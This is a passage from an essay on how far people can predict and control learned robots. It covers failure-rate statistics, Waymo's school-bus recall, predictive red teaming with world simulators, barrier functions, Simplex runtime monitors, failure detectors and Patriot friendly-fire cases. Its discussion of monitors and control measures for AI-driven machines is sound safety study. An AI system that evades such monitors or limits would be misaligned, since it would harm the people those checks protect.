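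Much of the activity is also hard to sort into ideas. Grant and colleagues trained programs that break a layer's activity into many features, only 64 of them active at a time, and matched features to 79 ideas about motion, objects and space. Switching off one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of idea and task, perhaps because several features carry the same idea. They also replaced π0.5's activity with a version rebuilt from the features. When they averaged over the 50 positions in each planned movement, the rebuilt version accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the original, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. A rebuilt version can therefore score above 95% on a standard measure and still lack information the robot needs.

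### The comparison with people and animals

One could fairly ask why robots should have to meet this standard, since passengers trust bus drivers and blind people trust guide dogs without knowing anything about neurons. Wortham and colleagues partly agree. They write that our picture of someone else's mind need not be accurate as long as it predicts well enough to guide our actions, and that ideally we would also know how inaccurate it is.

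But they add that our ability to understand others developed among people and animals, and may rest on assumptions that don't hold for machines. A person who can put a can of soup into a basket can also do it when the basket is five centimetres further left, so no employer would check. An examiner can learn a great deal about a learner driver from an hour's test because the examiner can assume that the learner recognises a woman pushing a bicycle. An examiner could draw far fewer conclusions from an hour with a robot. The people who thought R5 was mapping the room were probably making the same kind of assumption, since a person who wandered about and kept looking around might well be mapping it.

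People often give mistaken reasons for what they did, so it would be unfair to reject a robot's written reasons just because they are sometimes wrong. In one respect, robots are easier to understand than people. Engineers can put a driving model back in the same moment as often as they like, remove a fallen tree from the road and see whether the model still changes lanes, which nobody can do with a bus driver.

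How much understanding a person needs depends on their task. An engineer repairing a robot must be able to change a part and get the expected effect, and an accident investigator must identify the cause. A pedestrian only needs to predict whether the robot will stop, and can do that without knowing how it works if someone has measured how often it fails to stop.

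## Predicting how often a robot will fail

Measuring how often a robot stops gives an estimate of a rate, and people can sometimes forecast a rate well even when they cannot forecast any single action. If a robot arm drops one cup in a hundred, at moments nobody can foresee, it should still drop about 100 of the next 10,000 cups. If the drops are independent, the actual count will be within 10 (the square root of 100) of that forecast about two times in three. With more cups, this error shrinks as a share of the total, whereas forecasts of the Pioneer's position got worse with every second.

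*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report on military AI for the UN's disarmament research institute, separates two meanings of "predictable". A system is technically predictable if it performs about as well in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A search drone that found the missing person in 95% of building searches, in both exercises and real emergencies, would be technically predictable even if its operator never knew which room it would enter next. Forecasting its failure rate requires only technical predictability, but the forecast can be wrong in a kind of building where the drone hasn't been tested.

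### Miles without a failure

Suppose a robot has a small chance p of failing in any given mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, its chance of completing n attempts without a failure is about 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A robot with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of such a record, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate. Akanyeti and colleagues drove a robot through a gap 20 times without a miss, which gives a limit of about 15%, so the robot might still miss on one attempt in seven.

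People in the United States die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, 3/n must equal that rate:

n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Kalra and Paddock (2016) arrived at the same number in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that many miles, and a single death would increase the number of miles required.

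The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. It adds that 67 million miles would be enough for 50% confidence. The first change makes little difference, and 50% is a low standard for a question about deaths.

Showing that a car is somewhat better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the better cars about 44. Chance typically moves a count of 44 by 6 or 7, so a gap of 11 is barely enough to rule out luck. The paper criticises RAND, the carmaker Volvo and the technology company Mobileye for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. A larger improvement can be shown in far fewer miles.

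Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show self-driving cars to be safe before they went on sale, because existing fleets would need decades or centuries to drive far enough. One fleet has since driven nearly the distance they calculated, but it did so while carrying passengers.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives crashes per million miles.

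| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Waymo's cars were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes, where there were 48% fewer injuries.

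Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, taking Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, they used police reports and mileage from the same counties, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They published their methods in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data.

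Many human crashes never reach the police, which weakens the comparison. The researchers therefore raised the human injury rate, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74% instead of 82%. They did not correct the human rates for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

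The human figure also covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that this shows its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers or taxi drivers. It also points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Compared with cars built between 2018 and 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This answers the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers, and Waymo again helped conduct the study.

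These objections could shrink the advantage in injuries, but I doubt they could remove it. Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically reliable one.

### When the software or the city changes

The formula 3/n assumes the same chance of failure in every mile, including future miles. A software update can change that chance, because the cars then run a different program. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a version used for ten weeks would cover 20 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper limit would be 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate.

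Waymo therefore combines the miles of all its versions. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the past effect of the whole service. Successive versions share much of their code, so old miles surely provide some evidence about a new version, but there is no formula for how much. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo uses separate tests with their own pass marks.

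Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, which the company reports as a 100% reduction. But 3/n gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, and the human rate there is 0.22, so Atlanta's record is too short to show that the cars have fewer such crashes there than human drivers. In Los Angeles, the cars also had no such crashes, and they drove 67 million miles, which lowers the upper limit to 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

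Freeways were new to Waymo's service too, and the company has still driven too few miles on them to include them in its comparison. In 2026 it recalled its software because cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Another NHTSA recall notice that year concerned the risk that cars would slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

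American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove round its front and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October based on that single media report. Its investigators could not know where else this had happened, but they used the fleet's mileage to predict a failure rate. They concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened before, and they were right to expect more than one case.

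NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, explains the cause. Waymo had already designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software version of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it drove on.

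As with Uber's two rules in Tempe, the failure came from a combination. Anyone who knew about the older feature could have asked what a car would do if it wrongly concluded that it was blocking a school bus. The report doesn't say whether anyone at Waymo did. Engineers found the problem in October while investigating why cars were passing stopped buses more often. Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November.

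The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so none of these incidents affects the crash rates in Waymo's comparison. The cars could have kept passing buses for months while the published safety record improved.

Incidents continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 by late January, all recorded by cameras on its buses and some of them after the recall. In one case, according to a district letter quoted in Government Technology, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo not to operate at the start and end of the school day.

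At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus, and it sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus. The August software could not have caused that answer, but a bystander could not have distinguished this failure from one the software caused.

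In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. According to Engadget, the agency said that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. If so, the combination described in the recall report explains fewer than half of the incidents. The Straits Times reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

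Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has claimed that its cars are safer than people around school buses and handle thousands of encounters with them safely every week. That may be true, since even several dozen failures would be a small share of the total. But a bus driver in Austin could not have learned from an average over all encounters that a car that had stopped might start again with children in the road.

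### One program in three thousand cars

A person who misunderstands the rule about school buses will break it in one car, but when Waymo's program handled the rule incorrectly, every car running that version had the same fault. The average number of failures may be the same in both cases, but the pattern is different.

Suppose 3,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. The average is three stuck cars a day. If they get stuck independently, there will hardly ever be more than ten. If they all get stuck for the same reason, there may be none for almost three years and then 3,000 in one afternoon. Between these extremes, the spread of the daily count depends on ρ, the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together:

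variance = N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

Here N is the number of cars and p is each car's chance of failing. The square root of the variance, which is the typical distance from the average, is 1.7 cars when ρ is 0 and 9.6 cars when ρ is 0.01. Even with such a weak correlation, a tow-truck company that planned for independent failures would be badly short of trucks.

San Francisco saw something like this in December 2025. During a major power failure, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because the missing traffic lights confused them, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

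Shared failures also weaken the evidence from test miles, because the formula 3/n assumes that every mile is an independent trial. If 500 cars drive through the same power failure, engineers learn a lot about that power failure but little about how often power failures happen or how the cars would behave in the next one. A hundred million miles driven in one mild year may include no severe ice storm.

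Human errors are not fully independent either. Black ice can make many drivers skid on the same morning, and some of the people who passed the bus in Austin may have done so because others had. But a software update can change how a whole fleet applies the traffic rules overnight, and no single event does that to every driver in a country. Shared software also makes shared failures easier to correct. Waymo installed its new software in all 3,067 cars in less than two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,067 people that quickly. If the correction is incomplete, though, every car still has the same remaining fault.

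### Forecasting failures before release

Miles on the road reveal a failure after it has begun to happen. For learned policies, engineers would like to know in advance which changes in the surroundings will cause trouble. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, a study from Google DeepMind, tried to forecast this without moving the robot. Their method works like this:

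1. Take camera images from ordinary runs and have an image generator change one thing in each, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. A second AI model checks the changes.
2. Feed the altered images to the policy and record the internal numbers it computes from them.
3. Measure how far these numbers are from the nearest ones that the training images produce.
4. Count the images whose distance is above a threshold. Their share is the predicted failure rate.

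The researchers tested two policies that controlled an arm that grasps objects. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, so the researchers set the threshold to put about 35% of ordinary images above it. They then made predictions for twelve changes and checked them in more than 500 trials on the real arm.

On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues say both errors are roughly within the noise, since they ran only about 20 trials for each change. That is true of the smaller error. If the real success rate is 50%, chance alone produces an average error of about 9 points in 20 trials, but the larger error is about twice that.

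The method was better at ranking the changes than at giving exact rates. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The method correctly predicted that the change in height would do far more harm, which people might not have guessed. Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success rates. After further training on these, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other changes of light and background.

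The method works from images, so it cannot detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a cup being filled with lead shot. It also examines only the first moment of each run.

A later system from the same company generates the whole run as video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a video generator trained on robot recordings to show what a robot's cameras would see after a given movement. The policy responds to the generated images, the generator shows the result, and this repeats for eight seconds. In a comparison with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. For the best version, predicted and real success under different changes to the scene had a correlation of 0.86, which is less impressive than it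 sounds because it rests on only four kinds of change.

The simulator also found dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot in the video touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid while a pair of scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. The simulator produced these forecasts without putting anyone's hand near the gripper, and they are more useful than a success rate because they describe particular failures that engineers can then prevent.

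Several 2026 papers report closer agreement between simulators and reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 for 18 policies, each with 20 real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its simulator was given the movements the policies had made and only had to show the results. That is easier than forecasting what a policy will do when its own earlier movements have changed the scene. *DreamTrue* (2026) also started from given movements. It cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulation instead of a real robot.

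A high correlation is enough to choose the best of several policies. To decide whether that policy is good enough for a kitchen, engineers need to know its actual success rate there and what will make it fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven simulators of this kind reproduce failures accurately. They ran the same policies in these simulators and in a conventional simulation, which they used as the standard.

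The best of the seven simulators had a correlation of 0.60 with the conventional simulation on success rates. On the stage of the task at which different policies fail, no simulator had a correlation above 0.10. Repeating the conventional simulation gave correlations of 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for failure stages, so randomness in the runs explains little of the gap. In one task, a policy had to put blocks in order of size, and 66% of its runs failed when it tried to grasp the small block. In one simulator, only 6% failed there, and most of the failures happened later, when the robot put the block down. An engineer who relied on that simulator would have tried to fix how the robot puts the block down instead of how it grasps it.

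Zhang and colleagues also picked 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply. In 95.2% of the comparisons, the simulators predicted too small a change. In the most extreme example, a policy succeeded every time with a bottle at one angle and never after someone turned the bottle 20 degrees. Four simulators predicted that the turn would help, one predicted no effect, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. The 60 pairs are deliberately hard cases, but they are also where a wrong forecast does the most harm.

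Engineers can correct failure rates estimated in simulation with a small number of real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method called SureSim, which runs some of the same tests in simulation and on the real robot, then uses the differences to adjust the results of many simulated runs. If the simulated results predict the real ones poorly, the estimate is no more precise than one from the real trials alone.

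## Controlling a robot without predicting every action

Knowing how often a robot will fail does not limit the harm a failure causes. Factories have long used fences to limit that harm. A typical industrial arm stands in a cage, and opening the gate cuts the power to its motors. If the arm can reach 2 metres and the fence stands 2.5 metres from its base, people outside are out of reach even if the program picks every movement at random and nobody can predict where the arm will be a second later. This works as long as the fence can stop anything the gripper lets go of and nobody is inside when the arm starts.

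The cage lets people control the robot arm without predicting what it will do, because the cage limits every movement the arm could make. The popular reasoning, by contrast, concludes that people can control a robot because they can predict what it will do.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, seems to disagree. Scharre writes that when nobody supervises a machine in real time, people can control it only if they can accurately predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does. But this doesn't require a forecast of every action. The factory's engineers also have to predict how far the arm reaches and how strong the fence is. The methods below rely on a few facts about the robot's brakes, sensors and surroundings instead of a forecast of its behaviour, and they fail if those facts are wrong.

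### Braking before the wall

A delivery robot cannot work inside a cage, but its computer can calculate a boundary that changes with the robot's speed. Engineers call the formula for such a boundary a control barrier function. The roboticist Aaron Ames and colleagues gave the method its present form in the 2010s.

The formula, h, gives a number for every state of the robot. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Every command to the motors must then satisfy this condition:

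dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets h shrink quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where h is large, but not at all at the edge, where h is zero. A robot that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition therefore stays in the safe set. The formula h counts as a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, the robot has some available command that meets the condition.

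Suppose a delivery robot is driving straight at a wall d metres away, at a speed of v, and can brake at b = 1 metre per second squared. A suitable formula is the distance left minus the distance the robot needs to stop:

h = d − v² / (2b)

The distance to the wall shrinks by v every second, and an acceleration u makes the stopping distance grow by v · u / b every second. Putting both into the condition gives the highest acceleration the robot may use:

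u ≤ b · (γh / v − 1)

The table gives this limit for a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with γ set to 1 per second. A negative number means the robot must brake.

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 |

The robot's ordinary controller proposes an acceleration, and a short piece of code lowers it to the limit if it is too high. A proposal of 0.3 passes unchanged at 5 metres from the wall and becomes −0.5 at 3 metres. The robot would stop before the wall whether the proposals came from a learned policy with 5 billion numbers or from a random number generator.

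The guarantee depends on the robot braking at the rate used in the formula. If a wet floor halves the braking, a robot that starts to brake 2 metres from the wall hits it at 1.4 metres per second. The guarantee also depends on the obstacle staying still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in the two seconds it needs to stop, so the formula has to include their speed. Finally, the laser scanner has to measure d correctly, which it won't do if the obstacle is a glass door.

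Engineers can add margins for all of these. It is harder to find a suitable formula for a machine with many joints, and to show that a permitted command always exists. Limits can also conflict. A robot between a wall and an approaching forklift may have no command that keeps it clear of both.

### A simple controller in reserve

Another arrangement, called Simplex, combines a complicated controller that does the job well, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a runtime monitor that switches from the first to the second when a limit is about to be broken. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the older control rules of the 747.

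The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while it can still stop the robot in time. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, the monitor checks the robot ten times a second, and the complicated controller might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. A robot moving at 2 metres per second could then reach 2.1 metres per second and travel about 20 centimetres before the next check, and it would need another 2.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the wall is about 2.4 metres away. If it checked only twice a second, it would have to switch at 4.25 metres.

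Engineers who use Simplex have to get only the monitor and the simple controller right, which may take a few hundred lines of code. They don't have to understand the complicated controller. But the monitor and the simple controller may share a weakness with it. If all three rely on the same laser scanner, for example, none of them will detect the glass door.

The fallback may also be wrong in a given situation. After the collision in San Francisco, the Cruise taxi pulled over, which was supposed to be the safe response. In Tempe, the Volvo's own emergency braking might have served as an independent backup, but Uber had switched it off.

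### Proving that a limit holds

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of a robot, has a stated property in every case the proof covers. No general method can settle such questions for every program, but engineers only need proofs about their own programs.

Learned programs long seemed too hard to verify. Katz, Barrett and colleagues made a well-known start in *Reluplex* (2017) by checking neural networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. One version of the system has 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "no conflict" to a sharp turn.

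Each network has 300 units that pass on a number if it is positive and output zero if it isn't. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to linear formulas that a computer can check easily, but 300 units allow 2^300 such patterns, or about 10^90. The researchers' tool fixes a unit only when it has to, so it can rule out enormous numbers of patterns at once. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "no conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. It also found inputs that made networks violate some other requirements, and in several cases it ran out of time.

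The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 adjustable numbers each. Later tools can prove properties of image classifiers with millions, but usually only narrow ones, such as that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. A policy like π0.7 is roughly a thousand times larger than those classifiers, and no published proof seems to cover the behaviour of a model that size.

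Faster computers may solve the problem of size, but stating what to prove would still be difficult. "Close, straight ahead and approaching" is easy to write as limits on five numbers. A small colour photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers, and nobody can write down limits on them that describe every picture containing a human hand. Without such limits, nobody can state the theorem that a robot never closes its gripper on a hand.

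Proving properties of ordinary software now takes much less human work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. The project was done with the company Theorem. A computer checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Englert and colleagues wanted producers to supply a proof with every intelligent machine, which looks far more practical now than it did in 2014.

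One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful in a robot, since a program that crashes while an arm is swinging can hurt someone. But the theorem covers only the computer's memory, so it would still hold if the robot drove into a glass door. In Tempe, Uber's software also ran without crashing and correctly applied two badly chosen rules.

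Engineers can try to prove a claim about the world, such as that a robot never hits anyone. But Smith's objection applies whether Claude or a mathematician writes the proof, and this proof would cover only people who walk the way the engineers' model assumes.

### Stopping in time

All this is still necessary when a robot has a stop button, because somebody has to press it in time. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and react, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time and another 2 metres while braking. The button also doesn't help people who lack the information that they should press it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who fall because they can't sense where their limbs are.

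Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a machine can do before someone corrects it. This depends on the hazard of the task and how long the correction takes. A robot vacuum that goes wrong for a minute may scratch a chair. In a car at motorway speed in dense traffic, a steering wheel in front of an inattentive person is "merely the illusion of control".

Stopping some robots is dangerous. When someone cuts the power to a factory arm, brakes lock its joints, but a humanoid that balances on two legs falls. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A limp humanoid would probably crumple instead, but it could still injure a child standing next to it.

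Engineers therefore distinguish between cutting the power at once and stopping the machine before cutting the power. A humanoid could crouch or sit down before switching off, but only if its battery, sensors and balance controller are working, and a fault in one of these may be the reason someone pressed the button. A separate, simpler balance controller, as in Simplex, would help with faulty software but not with a broken ankle motor.

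Safety standards have not caught up with industrial robots that have to balance actively. When the British standards body, BSI, presented the proposal for a new standard, no international standard covered these robots, and the existing ones for factory arms and driverless trucks left out their hazards. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a robot parts maker that belongs to the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to 2028.

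The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), is still a committee draft, which means that national standards bodies are commenting on it and a wider vote has yet to come. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid that folds laundry in someone's home. A second part will deal with how companies fit such robots into their workplaces.

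### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members, even though people were supervising it both times.

On 24 March a Patriot battery fired at a British Tornado. The computer had classified the plane as a radar-homing missile, and the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed. According to Scharre, a human operator had to approve the shot, and did so after accepting the computer's classification. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the system's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. If Scharre is right, requiring human approval made no difference, because the operator had no independent way to check the classification and was not in the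 habit of doubting the computer.

After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. This was a sound limit, because a launcher on standby cannot fire. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that the officer in charge then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, a launcher that becomes ready fires at any threat the system has registered. A Patriot missile flew towards the false target, probably picked up a nearby US Navy F-18 with its seeker, and killed the pilot.

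The officer either did not know that the system was in automatic mode or forgot. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the reprimand an Army board recommended was unwarranted. The program followed its instructions, and the officer could have predicted the shot by knowing that the system was in automatic mode. The officer misunderstood the standby order, since nobody had made it obvious that lifting it also gave the order to fire.

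The same Patriot system had fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them did any damage. But friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions in those weeks, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed those aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million times would make that mistake three times. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

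A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Hawley calls a complex automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode and so has a stake in this conclusion, but the case of the woman in the driver's seat in Tempe makes it more credible.

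Scharre draws a more hopeful lesson. The operators could not prevent the first error, but people could halt the system afterwards, whereas a weapon with nobody to stop it might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is partly speculation, but it is reasonable to think that supervisors can limit how often a machine repeats a mistake, even when it acts too fast for them to catch the first one. The Army later changed the training so that operators practise questioning the system's classifications, though Hawley thought the training was still too short.

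### Alarms for learned robots

Barrier functions and Simplex monitors require someone to write the limit as a formula, and there is no formula for when a robot is about to ruin a shirt. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a learned policy is going wrong while it is running.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes Sentinel, a monitor built from recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. One part of it compares the policy's successive plans. If a policy plans 50 positions and carries out 15 before planning again, the old and new plans overlap for 35 positions. If the old plan went round a cup on the left and the new one goes round on the right, the arm may hit the cup. Since such policies choose partly at random, the monitor compares whole sets of possible plans, so that ordinary variation doesn't set it off. The other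 part has an AI model judge from video whether the robot is making progress on the task.

The robot needs both checks because it can fail while moving smoothly. The arm that put the soup on the floor beside a moved basket probably had consistent plans. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the two parts of Sentinel together detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

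Later detectors differ mainly in the signs they use. *SAFE* (2025) turns the policy's internal numbers into a single score for how likely the run is to fail. After training on successful and failed runs, it did better than the earlier methods it was compared with on tasks left out of the training. The internal signs of failure therefore seem to be partly the same from task to task. *ActProbe* (2026) uses no internal data and finds two numbers sufficient, the disagreement between successive plans and the size of the planned movements. It therefore takes little compute and works on a model whose maker keeps its workings secret, but I expect it to miss many of the smooth failures. *ReAP* (2026) tries to warn earlier by predicting the risk of the movement the robot is about to make, whereas older monitors recognise a failure once the camera can see it.

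Any such score needs a threshold, and one way to set it is conformal prediction. An operator records 19 successful runs, notes the highest warning score in each, and uses the largest of the 19 as the threshold. If another successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds whether or not anyone understands the policy.

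The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also applies only while conditions stay the same, and robots often fail because conditions have changed. A burst of alarms after someone moves the camera may signal real failures or only a shift in the scores.

When failures are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, for the same reason that Patriot was dangerous to friendly aircraft. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but wrongly interrupts 10% of the successful runs. It gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A person who has to respond to all 140 will soon be tempted to switch the detector off.

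### What the EU will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but six high-risk categories need an independent assessor. In Parltrack's summary, the six include vehicle lifts, cartridge-powered impact tools, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that have such systems built in.

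Whether the rule applies depends on what the learned part does. If a factory robot uses a learned model to detect people and stop, an independent body has to assess that model. If the robot's arm movements are learned but a laser scanner with hand-written rules stops it, the rule doesn't apply. This makes sense by the reasoning behind Simplex, because people's safety depends on the part that enforces the limit.

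It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model whose numbers stay fixed after training, as π0.7's do while a robot is working. The text adopted in 2023 exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" (Council of the European Union, 2023), so a manufacturer could argue that a fixed model is exempt. But Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a fixed model may still count if its training prepared it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. However, the adopted text justifies the rule partly by such systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a fixed model has both.

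The European Union amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 to avoid overlap with its AI Act. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the changes, none of which alters the self-evolving categories. Assessors will therefore have to examine learned safety functions for about a year and a half before the AI-specific requirements apply. Manufacturers may use standards from the AI Act in the meantime, but the EU postponed that act's high-risk rules partly because the standards were late.

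### What tighter limits cost

A limit that always holds has to allow for the worst case, even if that case is rare. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot must be able to stop if someone steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it can drive no faster than 1 metre per second. If the floor might be wet and halve the braking, the limit falls to about 0.7 metres per second. A 200-metre trip that would take 100 seconds at 2 metres per second then takes about 283 seconds. The robot has to drive this slowly on every trip, though on many of them the floor is dry and no one steps out.

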